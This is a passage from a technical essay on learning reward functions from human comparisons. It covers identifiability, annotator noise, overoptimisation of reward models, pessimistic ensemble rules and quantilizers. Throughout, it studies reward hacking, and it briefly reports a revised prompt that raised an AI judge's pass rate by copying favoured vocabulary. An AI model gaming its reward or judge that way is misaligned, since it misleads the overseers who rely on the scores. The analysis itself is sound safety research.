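The problem can also affect outputs that people have compared. Suppose they compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes. Adding 5 to the reward of every recipe changes no prediction about these comparisons, but it could decide whether a system offers a recipe or a poem. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that, for a fixed list of outputs, the Bradley–Terry model can determine all the rewards up to a constant if the comparison graph is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from each output to every other.

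In practice, reward models score outputs by their features, so comparing A with B also affects the score of a similar C. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure how much this helps. For two reward functions f and g, they take the average squared difference between the score gaps that f and g predict on the compared pairs, and divide it by the variance of f − g across the outputs of interest. *Connectivity* is the smallest value of this ratio over all pairs of reward functions that the model can represent. When it is near zero, at least two functions nearly agree on the comparisons but differ substantially on the outputs of interest, so their detection-error probability will stay near 0.5 even after many comparisons.

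Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four data sets and tested them all on general instruction-following questions from UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Average gap between scores | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2 |

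The two data sets with the lowest connectivity concentrate on safety. How much a given number of comparisons narrows the set therefore depends on what people compared. Accuracy here means agreement with another reward model, which relabelled the test questions, so it isn't a direct measure of human judgement.

### Which differences matter

An objective is *partially identifiable* when several reward functions would fit even unlimited data equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions various kinds of data can't separate. Let f(R) be the unlimited data that reward function R would produce, and g(R) the behaviour someone wants to derive from R. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R) = f(R′) always implies g(R) = g(R′). The paper doesn't frame this in terms of detection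 errors, but it follows that two reward functions with the same f(R) have a detection-error probability of 0.5 at every sample size.

Some of these differences have no effect on behaviour. Suppose one reward function gives a robot 10 points for delivering a parcel. Another gives 4 for picking it up and 6 for delivering it, and deducts the 4 if the robot puts it down elsewhere. Ignoring discounting, a completed delivery scores 10 under both, so comparing completed runs can't distinguish the two functions. There is no need to distinguish them, because the same *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, is best under both.

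Other differences matter a great deal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that adding a constant to the reward can change the best policy in tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails. In a maze, a reward of −1 per step makes it best to leave quickly, while +1 per step makes it best to stay. If people compare clips of equal length, the constant cancels out, so their choices can't distinguish the two reward functions. Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the difference.

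A difference between two reward functions that is harmless in training can also become harmful in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability during training. Rewards of 1 for each have the same average as rewards of 3 for X and −1 for Y, so an expert would behave identically under either function. If the action always leads to Y after deployment, it is worth 1 under the first function and −1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned from this kind of demonstration can be essentially unconstrained wherever the effects of actions have changed. Comparing X directly with Y would distinguish the two functions.

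Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much the ambiguity matters for a decision. They consider all the reward functions consistent with the feedback and find the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Its largest possible loss is the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for that decision. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 2, people's choices show that A is worth 0.4 more than B, and nobody has compared C with either. For a choice between A and B, the uninformativeness is zero. If the system can also choose C, its safest single choice is A, but A could be 1.6 worse than the best option, because A might be worth 0.4 and C might be worth 2. More comparisons of A and B won't reduce this possible loss.

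### Noise and disagreement

Annotators sometimes choose the answer they value less. The Bradley–Terry model allows for these mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues show that they can be useful because their frequency reveals how much more the annotators value one answer than the other. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1.2 and 2 under one reward function and 0, 1.2 and 10 under another. Annotators who never made mistakes would choose identically between these outcomes under both functions. However, an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes is worth 1 under the first function and 5 under the second, so it is better than a certain 1.2 only under the second. Bradley–Terry annotators would choose the best outcome over the middle one 69 per cent of the time under the first function and almost always under the second, so their choices make the two functions easy to tell apart.

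This works only if mistakes follow the assumed formula. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, uses a more general one:

log odds of preferring A to B = η + β(r(A) − r(B))

In this formula, β is the attention the annotator gives to the difference, and η (not the radius here) is a default, such as a liking for longer answers. In the first example, halving β lowers the preference for A from 60 to 55 per cent and raises the number of comparisons needed from about 160 to about 640. Xing proves that if β is zero, no test can guarantee an error rate below one half. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, the equivalent of β varied sixfold between people. For small gaps, that implies a 36-fold difference in the number of judgements needed.

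When β and η are unknown, the choices reveal only the combined log odds. Xing shows that any reward function can fit them if the defaults are free to vary. A rival reward function combined with the right defaults would therefore have a detection-error probability of 0.5, even on pairs that people had compared thousands of times.

Ignoring differences in attention can also lead to the wrong ranking. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Annotators prefer A to B and A to C 60 per cent of the time, but prefer B to C 88 per cent of the time because C's flaws are obvious beside B. The majority is right about every pair, yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would make the analyst more confident in this ranking without correcting it.

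Some evidence suggests that real choices violate the model. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two language models. Circular preferences accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation, compared with an expected 2.5 per cent if each language model had a single score. The misfit was small and weakened when ties counted as half-wins. Pooling votes from different people and questions could have caused it.

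Disagreement between annotators can hide a preference completely. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward gap between two answers by a scale that depends on the annotator's background. The scale is zero for someone who chooses at random and negative for someone who tends to choose the worse answer. If half the annotators choose A over B 60 per cent of the time and the other half 40 per cent, the pooled figure is 50 per cent, the same as if nobody had a preference. Recording who made each choice helps if background explains the disagreement. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that if the groups are hidden, choices between pairs can't identify them, and annotators would have to rank three or more answers. A negative scale also treats one group as mistaken, but its members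 may want something different, and more data can't settle which is true.

### Optimisation and coverage

A coverage guarantee applies to the distribution that produced the data, but optimising a system against a reward model changes which outputs the system produces. Suppose the model's error band contains the true reward for 99 per cent of ordinary answers, and the model overrates the other 1 per cent so badly that they outscore the rest. A system that gives the first answer it writes will give an overrated one 1 per cent of the time. If it writes 100 answers and gives the one with the highest score, it will give an overrated one 63 per cent of the time. With the same reward model, the error band now contains the true reward for only 37 per cent of the answers people receive.

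A band with 99.9 per cent coverage would raise the figure back to 90 per cent, but writing 1,000 answers would lower it to 37 per cent again. The confidence level therefore has to rise with the amount of optimisation. Training can worsen the problem by leading the system to produce kinds of answers it rarely or never gave before.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) paired a true reward function with an imperfect proxy in small simulated environments, such as grid mazes, and optimised the proxy with increasing force. In 19.3 per cent of experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Their explanation is that early improvements usually raise both rewards, but once the system reaches the limits of what the environment allows, it can raise the proxy further only by giving up something that may count towards the true reward. The 19.3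 per cent depends on how they generated the environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in language models.

### Validation without the true objective

Developers can set aside some comparisons and check whether the reward model predicts them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends doing this and also checking how the resulting system behaves, because a reward model's raw score isn't an absolute measure of value. But if annotators make a systematic mistake in the training comparisons, they probably make it in the held-out ones too.

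The analyst can also misinterpret choices that contain no mistakes. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like the taste or may only want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which an agent can reach a valuable goal only by passing through a state with a reward of −1 per step. People who think ahead prefer clips that end in that state, because the goal comes next. A standard learning method infers that they value the state itself. The agent then stays there forever and gets the lowest possible average reward.

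Marklund and colleagues prove that a reward function learned from people's comparisons can be wrong even when the number of comparisons is unlimited. When people compare single steps, the mistaken reward function predicts every choice probability exactly, so held-out comparisons couldn't reveal the problem. An analyst who used them to tune the size of the uncertainty set would see no reason to include the true objective.

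### Adding assumptions

One response is to restrict which reward functions the set can contain. Liu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the compared answers vary enough in those features, the comparisons determine all the weights and give a confidence interval for any answer, including one that nobody has compared. Liu and colleagues also fix part of the annotators' scale in advance, because the data couldn't otherwise separate that scale from the reward.

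These intervals can be narrow for C only because of the assumption. If C has a flaw that the features don't capture, comparisons of A and B won't reveal it. A weaker assumption is that similar outputs have similar rewards, much as the charging company assumed a limit on how quickly demand changes with price. The uncertainty about C then grows with C's distance from the nearest compared output, but the analyst still has to decide how quickly rewards can change.

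Additional feedback can replace some assumptions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets each answer's reward vary around a mean, and shows that comparisons alone can't determine both the mean and the spread. Knowing how likely each answer is to exceed each of two fixed quality levels is enough to determine both, but only for the kinds of questions and answers in the data.

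### Asking where the rivals disagree

A developer who can collect 1,000 comparisons could use them all on A and B, but the detection-error probability for rivals that differ about C would stay at 0.5. If the competing predictions for A and C are also 60 and 50 per cent, about 160 comparisons of each pair would bring both detection-error probabilities down to 0.10. Choosing comparisons in this way is called *active learning*.

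*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual approach to choosing comparisons, which is to calculate how much each would add to the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data determine the reward function. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that precision is the wrong aim when only the preferred answer matters. If the interval for one reward gap runs from 0.5 to 2.5 and the interval for another runs from −0.1 to 0.3, they would ask about the second gap because its sign is still unclear, even though the first interval is wider.

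In their analysis, the number of labels needed to tell which of two options is better is roughly proportional to (uncertainty/gap)², where the gap is the difference in reward between them. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many labels. They prove that one of their methods comes close, up to a constant, to the smallest number of labels that could classify every pair correctly. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that there are no exact ties. Stopping once the sign of each gap is clear is also unsuitable for a system that must choose between gambles, because that choice depends on the size of the gaps.

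*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that its methods for actively selecting comparisons matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as a sixth of the annotated data. But *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that active selection did much worse than random selection on two of its simulated tasks. It suggests that such methods may struggle with labels from many people because those labels mix different preferences.

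These results mostly measure the accuracy of the reward model or the performance of the trained system. Uninformativeness would more directly measure how much a question narrows the set for a particular decision. In the example with rewards between 0 and 2, enough comparisons of A with C would reduce uninformativeness from 1.6 to almost zero. A developer could choose questions by how much they are expected to lower it, although computing it for a large language model would be difficult.

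New questions can also help with the shift caused by optimisation, if developers ask people to compare the trained system's own outputs. Further training changes those outputs, so developers would have to keep asking. The answers help only if annotators can judge what they see, and Xing points out that choosing better questions can't make up for a lack of attention.

### Choosing the size by judgement

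When the evidence can't settle how wrong the objective could be, someone has to choose a limit. Karwowski and colleagues express this limit as the angle between the proxy and the true reward function. They treat each function as a list of numbers and leave out the parts that don't affect how it ranks policies. An angle of zero means the two functions rank every policy in the same order. Unlike relative entropy, the angle can be large even when two reward functions predict the same comparisons.

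The method stops optimising the proxy when going further could reduce reward under some reward function within the chosen angle of it. This happens when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below the sine of the angle times its highest possible rate. The threshold is half the highest rate at 30 degrees and 17 per cent of it at 10 degrees.

In simulations where the angle was known, the method prevented every fall in the true reward, but it gave up an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. At the stopping point, most reward functions within the angle would still have risen, so the rule gives up likely gains to guard against an unlikely loss. If the chosen angle is too small, the method may do no better than unrestrained optimisation.

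Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the learning method and the amount of data, or by asking experts to evaluate the true reward directly. The first approach has trouble with outputs that nobody has compared. The second avoids this problem only if experts can judge the unusual outputs that optimisation produces.

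## How much to discount an uncertain learned reward

Stopping the optimisation early, as Karwowski and colleagues propose, limits learning across all answers, including those with reliable scores. *Pessimism* is more selective. It lowers each option's estimated value by an amount that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate, though someone still has to decide how much to deduct. The system can then keep improving where its reward model is reliable and avoid answers whose high scores may be mistakes.

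### Training against a reward model

Developers usually train language models on people's preferences by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages. Developers first train the language model to imitate good example answers, then fit a reward model to people's comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model.

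Most developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀ be the starting model's distribution of answers, π the trained model's distribution and r the reward model's score. Developers then maximise

E_π[r] − β × (relative entropy of π from π₀)

The best π multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives an answer 1 per cent of the time, and this answer scores 1 while all others score 0. The trained model gives it 2.7 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 99.6 per cent of the time with β = 0.1.

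If the score of 1 was a mistake, a small β makes a rare bad answer the usual one. *Overoptimisation* means raising a reward model's scores past the point where true quality starts to fall. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The two models' scores diverged as training went on, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues recount in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026).

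Overoptimisation can also happen without training, when a system writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-N*. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. As N grew, the accuracy of the selected answers rose to 79.3 per cent, then fell to 71.5 per cent at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

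### An adversary who chooses the reward

A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, with no indication of how reliable it is. Developers can get a rough indication from a *reward ensemble*, which is several reward models trained separately. Hahami and colleagues treat the ensemble's scores for an answer as a distribution p of possible rewards. An adversary may replace p with any other distribution, at a price of θ per unit of relative entropy. This is the penalised problem for uncertain payoffs with the reward in place of utility, so the adversary again tilts the distribution exponentially towards low values. The answer is then worth

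−θ log E_p[exp(−r/θ)]

Hahami and colleagues call this the *effective reward* and train with it instead of the reward model's score. They set θ equal to β, which gives −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

They use this formula to explain three simpler rules that Thomas Coste and colleagues introduced for ensembles: the mean score, the minimum score, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to move away from p, so the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, moving costs nothing and the effective reward approaches the minimum. In between, the formula expands into a series:

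μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores and κ₃ measures their skew. Stopping after the second term gives the variance rule, with λ = 1/(2β). This is exact if the scores are normally distributed.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 1 and the other two score it at −1. The mean is 0.6, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 0.64.

| β | Adversary's probability of a reward of −1 | Effective reward | Variance rule |
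|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 23% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 93% | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At β = 1, the variance rule isn't cautious enough because it ignores the skew that the two low scores create. If all ten models scored a second answer at 0.2, the variance rule would rank the first answer higher, but the exact formula would rank it lower. Below β = 0.2, the variance rule is too cautious because it values the answer below every reward model's score, which the exact formula can't do. At β = 0.1, the adversary puts almost all the probability on −1 and incurs a penalty of 0.16, so the exact formula gives −0.84.

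Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as a default anyway, because small ensembles contain too little information to estimate the skew. Even the variance estimate has a standard error of about 71 per cent of the true value with five reward models. The exact formula also tends to overvalue answers in small ensembles, which often miss the low scores. If a fifth of all the reward models a developer could have trained would score the answer at −1, an ensemble of three has a 51 per cent chance of including none of them, in which case all the rules would value the answer at 1.

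The scores must also be on a common scale. Since comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, one reward model may score every answer 10 points lower than the other models do. Taking the minimum would then mean using only that model's scores.

These pessimistic rules judge each answer separately, so the adversary can choose a different reward model for each one. Suppose one model scores answer X at 1 and answer Y at −1, and another does the reverse. The minimum is −1 for both answers. But a system that gives each answer half the time earns an average reward of 0 under either model, much as a coin toss guaranteed an even chance with Ellsberg's urn. Judging the answers separately misses this protection. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still uses the minimum over an ensemble of reward estimates, along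 with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Whether β can set the discount

Developers normally tune λ by trial and error. Hahami and colleagues describe 1/(2β) as a "principled default" that removes the need to tune it. Their derivation supports the form of the rule but gives a coefficient of 1/(2θ), where θ sets how heavily the adversary is penalized. They set θ equal to β "for simplicity" and acknowledge that the two have different roles and need not be equal. They report no experiments on whether this choice works better than others.

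The choice of discount can greatly change how often the trained model gives an uncertain answer. Suppose the starting model gives the answer with ten conflicting scores 1 per cent of the time, every other answer is known to have a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. If the developer uses the mean score, the trained model gives this answer 80 per cent of the time. That falls to 5.6 per cent with θ = 1, and to about two in a million with θ = β.

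Tying the two together has a better justification than simplicity. Suppose a system can give many answers of a certain kind, all with the same true reward, and the reward model adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ to each score. Training favours the answers whose errors happen to be positive, which raises the share of the whole kind. On average, the errors multiply its weight by exp(σ²/(2β²)), which is about 7.4 when σ = 1 and β = 0.5. Deducting σ²/(2β) from every score of that kind divides the weight by the same factor. The tied coefficient therefore removes the advantage that noisy scores would otherwise have, and this argument doesn't assume an adversary.

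But the argument requires errors to be independent from one answer to the next. A reward model that overrates flattery makes a similar mistake on every flattering answer, and β doesn't affect the size of that mistake. Tying β and θ together also rules out some reasonable combinations. A developer with a poor starting model but reliable reward models would want a large θ and a small β, which lets the system change a lot. The tied coefficient is a sensible starting value when scoring errors are mostly random, but developers would still need to test it.

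The mathematics doesn't determine whether to be pessimistic at all. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic formula, β log E[exp(r/β)], which treats exp(r/β) as proportional to the chance that an answer is optimal and averages it over the possible rewards. For normal rewards, this adds σ²/(2β) to the mean. In the example with β = 1, the effective reward would be 0.81 instead of 0.18. Someone maximising expected reward minus the penalty for leaving the starting model would use the mean, 0.6. The reason to deduct anything is the fear that optimisation will favour answers the reward model mistakenly scores too highly.

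### A confidence region for the reward

Developers can also limit the adversary with a confidence region, which is a hard constraint instead of a price. Liu and colleagues apply this to a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Let φ be the list of an answer's features and ŵ the weights estimated from n comparisons. The curvature of the likelihood gives a matrix S² that describes how uncertain the weights are. The region is an ellipsoid around ŵ, with a size set by a number q. The lowest reward it allows for an answer is

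ŵ·φ − q √(φᵀS²φ/n)

The square root is the standard error of the answer's score. It is largest for answers whose features the comparisons barely covered. As with uncertain payoffs, the constraint deducts a multiple of the standard deviation, while the penalty deducts an amount based on the variance.

Pessimistic best-of-N picks the answer with the highest lower bound, which is the score minus q standard errors. Suppose a system writes three answers with scores of 2.0, 1.7 and 1.2 and standard errors of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Ordinary best-of-N picks the first. With q = 1.96, the lower bounds are 0.43, 1.11 and 1.00, so the pessimistic version picks the second. When q is above 2.5, it picks the third.

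The right q depends on what the region has to cover. Liu and colleagues take q from the normal distribution, where 1.96 gives a 95 per cent interval for a single answer chosen in advance. A system that picks from 128 answers needs all 128 intervals to hold at once, and dividing the 5 per cent chance of error among them raises q to 3.55. A region that contains the true weights, and so covers every possible answer, must allow for errors in all the features together. Their language-model experiments have 2,048 features, so q would have to be about 46. The insurer who covered a whole distribution to estimate one average had the same problem on a smaller scale.

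Liu and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the selected answer and the best candidate shrinks in proportion to q/√n. The gap depends on how well the comparisons cover the features of the best answers, so poor answers need less coverage. The proof requires a region that contains the true weights. It shows that a suitable confidence level exists, but not that 95 per cent is suitable. At q = 46, the guarantee would be about 24 times looser than at q = 1.96, and the rule would pick mostly by standard error.

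Miao and colleagues choose the strength of pessimism by monitoring the system's answers. Their penalty grows with an answer's *Mahalanobis distance* from the starting model's typical answers, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies. They prove that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the space of features their reward model learns. They also count the answers beyond a distance that fewer than 1 per cent of the starting model's answers should exceed. If the share of such answers climbs well above 1 per cent during training, the developer can strengthen the penalty or stop.

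### How performance changes with pessimism

To test pessimistic best-of-N, Liu and colleagues generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, selected from them using their own reward model and scored the selections with a stronger reward model. Pessimism raised the average score by between 0.7 and 2.2 per cent, depending on the number of candidates. With three other variants of best-of-N, it helped in 12 of 15 comparisons. Liu and colleagues give no margins of error for these small differences. Pessimism also did little to stop overoptimisation. As the number of candidates rose from 40 to 128, the stronger model's score fell from 295 to 244 without pessimism and from 300 to 250 with it.

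Yu and colleagues varied the amount of pessimism directly. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features from typical answers, and used its prediction error to measure how unusual an answer is. They put the reward score and the prediction error on the same scale, then mixed them with different weights, where 0 uses only the reward score and 1 uses only the prediction error.

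| Weight on uncertainty | Best accuracy at any N (%) | Accuracy at N = 512 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| 0.6 | 81.5 | 80.2 |
| 0.8 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 79.8 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need delicate tuning, and on GSM8K any weight from 0.6 upwards works well. But choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward score works almost as well as the best mixture, so most of the improvement comes from relying less on this reward model. On BigBench-Hard at N = 512, ignoring the score gave 22.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 11.0 per cent for a mixture and 1.7 per cent for the reward model alone. The best weight therefore depends on how bad the reward model is on the task, which a developer may not know beforehand.

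How uncertainty was measured mattered as well as how much weight it was given. When the network predicted random features instead of the reward model's own, accuracy at N = 512 never rose above 74.9 per cent. Larger networks that predicted the features more accurately led to slightly worse selections, apparently because they could also predict the features of unusual answers.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, are pessimistic about the training labels instead of the reward scores. Their data contain rankings of four answers to each prompt. With probability ρ, an adversary may replace a recorded ranking with the one that is worst for the language model being trained, which turns out to be the reverse of the model's own current ranking. The training loss is then a weighted average:

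(1 − ρ) × (loss on the recorded ranking) + ρ × (loss on the worst ranking)

They corrupted some of the training rankings by swapping two answers of similar quality or by moving a worse answer to the top. They then measured how well the trained model's rankings matched uncorrupted ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. These are the results for the larger of their two main models.

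| Corruption of the training rankings | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| similar answers swapped in 40% | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| similar answers swapped in all | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| worse answer moved to the top in 40% | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| worse answer moved to the top in all | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Across both models, ρ = 0.05 was better than no pessimism in all eight tests with corrupted rankings, while ρ = 0.10 was worse than none in seven of them. Taken literally, ρ is the share of rankings that might be wrong, so the uncertainty set would need a ρ of 0.4 or 1 to contain the truth. Those values would make the model learn largely from rankings that contradict it. A much smaller ρ works better, possibly because the adversary's errors are far more damaging than the real ones.

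In a further experiment, the language model wrote its own answers and a reward model ranked them in groups of four. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with reference answers. The smaller model did best at ρ = 0.02, where it won 10.5 per cent of comparisons, up from 5.9 per cent without pessimism. The larger model did best at ρ = 0.05, where it won 28.9 per cent, up from 23.8 per cent. Wu and colleagues accept that developers have to tune ρ and leave methods for setting it automatically to future work.

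The choice between the mean, the minimum and the variance rule may matter less than having an ensemble at all. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, used five judges to pick from 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. The minimum and a rule that penalises uncertainty each picked a correct answer 10.8 per cent of the time and the mean 10.0 per cent, which is well within the margin of error. Using five judges instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average and made the selected answers' scores less inflated. Only 3 per cent of the language model's answers were correct, so a small difference between the rules would have been hard to detect.

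### Errors that every reward model shares

All the ensemble rules measure uncertainty by how much the reward models disagree, so more pessimism can't correct a mistake that all the models share. If all ten models score a flattering but wrong answer at 1, then the mean, the minimum, the variance rule and the exact formula all value it at 1, whatever β is.

Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped, but some mistakes remained because every member made them. Afrin and Shihab report that Eisenstein's team had more success with reward models that already differed before fine-tuning than with models that differed only in their fine-tuning. The team also found that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

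Afrin and Shihab's analysis shows how much disagreement can miss. Suppose each of J reward models makes an error c + u, where c is the same for every model and u is independent. Then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected variance of the scores around their mean = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The second quantity, which the variance rule uses, doesn't contain c. In an experiment with four judges, Afrin and Shihab found that averaging them reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent judges would. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between any two judges' errors. If one judge's error has a variance of 1, the mean of the four has an error variance of 0.67, but the expected variance of their scores is only 0.33. The variance rule would therefore deduct half as much as it should. Adding more similar judges can't bring the mean's error variance below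 0.56.

The figure of 1.5 is uncertain because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another AI judge. Random mistakes by that judge look like errors shared by the other four, which would make the figure too low. If that judge makes the same mistakes as the other four, those mistakes don't show up in the comparison, and the figure is too high.

Searching through more answers increases the harm from shared errors. If the errors have thin enough tails, the selected answer's quality is overstated on average by at most √(2v log K), where v is the error variance of the mean score and K is the number of answers. For the four judges, this limit is 2.15 with 32 answers and 2.88 with 512. Adding an unlimited number of similar judges would lower the limit for 32 answers only to 1.97.

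Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer who tries to compensate with a larger deduction can never tell from the scores whether to double it or multiply it by ten. Adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. An account of the answers' quality in which the judges are right can therefore fit the scores as well as one in which they all share a mistake. The detection-error probability stays at 0.5, as it does for answers nobody has compared.

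Only outside evidence about quality can separate the two accounts. Afrin and Shihab suggest comparing the ensemble with two other measures of quality whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's. The average product of the two gaps estimates the variance of the ensemble's error, including the part its members share, because the other measures' errors cancel out. They tried this on maths problems, using an answer-checking program and a separate reward model as the two measures. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit on the ensemble's error was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs. Open-ended questions are harder still, because no program can check the answers. When they scored answers to such questions with two reward models from different families, the correlation between the scores was −0.21.

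## How far to let an agent depart from a trusted policy

Even when the scores don't reveal an error, a developer can limit how strongly the system optimizes for them. The developer picks a *base policy*, a trusted way of behaving such as imitating people who do the job well, and limits how far the system can depart from it. The penalty β on moving away from a starting model is one such limit. Other limits come with guarantees that don't depend on knowing where the reward model is wrong.

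### Choosing at random from the best actions

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which limits optimisation by adding randomness. The system ranks the base policy's possible actions by their estimated value, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. Within that fraction, each action keeps the relative frequency it has under the base policy. With q = 1, the system imitates the base policy, and as q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action that the base policy might take. A developer could approximate q = 0.01 by having a language model write 1,000 answers and choosing one at random from the ten with the highest scores.

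Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base policy and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions outside the top fraction have a Q(a) of zero. The others have their probability divided by q, so Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be a hidden cost that the proxy objective misses, and suppose it is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × (base policy's expected cost)

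Suppose people doing a job cause a hidden cost that averages 0.0001 per decision, and the developer can tolerate 0.01. To keep 0.0001/q from exceeding 0.01, q must be at least 0.01. The developer doesn't need to know which actions are costly, because the bound holds even if all the costly ones are in the top 1 per cent.

No other rule with the same guarantee has a higher estimated value than a quantilizer. If a rule chose some action a with probability above γ(a)/q, its expected cost would exceed the bound if that action were the only costly one. A rule that respects the bound for every possible cost must therefore choose each action with probability at most γ(a)/q. Such a rule maximizes estimated value by giving the highest-scoring actions that maximum until the probabilities add up to one, as a quantilizer does.

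The penalty β has no such cap. In the earlier example, with β at 0.1, a mistaken score of 1 raised an answer's probability from 1 per cent to 99.6 per cent. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would give that answer at most 10 per cent of the time, however high its score. Best-of-N also has a cap, because an answer can win only if it is among the N candidates, so its probability is at most N times its base probability. Best-of-100 therefore has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, though the quantilizer's average score is at least as high.

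Limiting relative entropy from the base policy is also a poor way to limit harm. Suppose a disaster happens once in 10,000 decisions under the base policy and once in 100 under a trained system. The expected harm from it is 100 times higher, but the relative entropy is only 0.036. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues more generally that distance from the base policy doesn't determine how vulnerable a system is, since a small change can concentrate probability on a nearby mistake in the scoring. Limits on the size of an edit can be misleading too. Wahi reports that a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying vocabulary the judge favoured, while the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

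### When the cost bound fails

The bound requires that the hidden cost is never negative, so the proxy may overrate actions but not underrate them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without this condition. It splits the true reward into an explicit part, which the system knows, and an implicit part, which the designer left out. Suppose half of the base policy's actions have an implicit reward of 1 and the other half −1. The average is zero, so the base policy looks harmless. But if the harmful half have higher explicit rewards, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only those, and its average implicit reward is −1.

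If the implicit reward averages at least −k under the base policy and is never above c, then its average under the quantilizer is at least

−k/q − c(1 − q)/q

With k = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, the first term is −0.01. If the proxy can also underrate actions by up to 0.01, the second term is −0.99. A hidden benefit that small can make the guarantee a hundred times weaker because it could offset much larger harms in the base policy's average.

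Carey also proves that when implicit rewards have a lower limit but no upper limit, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has a better guarantee than any quantilizer in between. With no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks where the main concern is unintended harm and ordinary behaviour has few large hidden benefits.

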